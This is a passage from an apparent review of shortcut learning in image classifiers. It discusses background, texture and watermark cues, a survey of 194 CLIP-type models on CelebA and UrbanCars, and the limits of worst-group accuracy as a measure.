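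Pretraining on more data produced a larger trade-off in one case. A vision transformer pretrained on 3.6 billion images lost 19.8 points on drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, while one trained only on ImageNet lost 50.4. But the pretrained model had a background gap of 10.4 points, compared with 5.4 for the ImageNet model. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole pretrained model instead of fitting only a new last layer, its gap fell to 4.4, so the gap did not depend on pretraining alone.

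### A survey of 194 image-text models

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) examined whether larger models cope better with several shortcuts. It tested 194 publicly available CLIP-type models, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, without training them further. The table gives rank correlations.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
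|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

CelebA has one known shortcut feature, gender, and UrbanCars has two. ImageNet accuracy poorly predicted performance on UrbanCars. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2% on UrbanCars.

These correlations could arise even if model size had no effect, because models of different sizes also tend to differ in design and training data. The survey therefore makes 26 comparisons between models that differ only in size. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 of them, but on UrbanCars it was better in 12 and worse in 13, with an average change of −4.2 points. Some changes were much larger. In one series of three models, worst-group accuracy went from 82.4% to 34.4% to 50.4% as size increased.

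The evidence that careful data filtering helps is also mixed. Models trained on one filtered dataset of about two billion images averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered dataset of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the difference to filtering alone, but the averages come from different models. In another comparison, at the scale of one billion images, models trained on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same collection both averaged 62.0%.

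The wording of the prompts also affects the results. The survey compared each picture with phrases such as "a photo of a sedan car" and "a photo of a truck car". With 80 other templates, the correlation between model size and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19, and the correlation for data size rose from 0.41 to 0.49. The general pattern remained, but the claim that model size is irrelevant depends partly on the prompts.

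Worst-group accuracy is also an imperfect measure of reliance on shortcut cues here. Suppose a model recognises 95% of country cars and 50% of urban cars, regardless of the background or the other object in the image. Its worst-group accuracy is 50%, although it uses neither cue. The gap may arise because the prompts describe country cars better.

Results for separate groups make this less likely to be the whole explanation. Model size correlated with accuracy at 0.52 when both cues matched the car, 0.49 when only the background conflicted, 0.25 when only the object did, and 0.16 when both did. If larger models merely favoured one kind of car, there would be no obvious reason for the correlation to fall as more cues conflict.

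The survey is good evidence that a model's size and ImageNet score do not reliably indicate whether it will resist several shortcuts. It is weaker evidence about how enlarging a particular model or giving it more data would affect its resistance. Finding out would require training models that differ in only one respect, then changing the cues in the same pictures and testing with several sets of prompts.

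### Comparing backgrounds, textures and symbols

| | Background | Texture | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extent | Often most of the picture | The object's surface | Usually a small area, though a watermark can cross the picture |
| Usual origin | Real habitats and settings, plus people's choices about where to take pictures | The object's material, skin or fur | The source of the pictures, or deliberate planting |
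| Ease of isolation | Fairly easy with an outline of the object, but pasting leaves traces | Hard, because most edits also affect shape | Easy for a known mark, hard for an unknown one |
| Evidence of reliance | Strong, with control images that keep the background's class the same | Strong when texture and shape conflict, disputed for ordinary photographs | Strong for planted marks and a few real ones, with little known about how common others are |

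The evidence does not support ranking background, texture and symbol cues by how strongly networks rely on them. In the ImageNet table, altering the texture lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 69.4 points, while its background gap was 5.2 points. These figures are not directly comparable, because stylising a picture also damages the object, whereas the background gap excludes the damage from cutting and pasting. The three kinds of cue may also differ in how well they predict the label.

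The experiments with planted cues come closer to equal conditions. Shrestha and colleagues made their seven cues equally predictive, but their backgrounds were plain colours and their objects were digits. In one experiment with cats and dogs, Alavi gave a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and faint stripes the same 95% match with the label, but did not include natural scenes. The bird photographs had natural scenes and a watermark, but the scenes were more predictive than the watermark.

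No one appears to have run an experiment in which a natural scene, an object's surface texture and a small mark are equally predictive of the label in the same photographs. It also seems that no one has removed each cue in turn from such photographs, retrained the whole network and measured how much it relies on the other two.

Making the cues equally available would be harder and perhaps not useful, because a background shrunk to the size of a signature is no longer a background. A more practical experiment would hold predictivity constant and show each cue at several realistic sizes and strengths.
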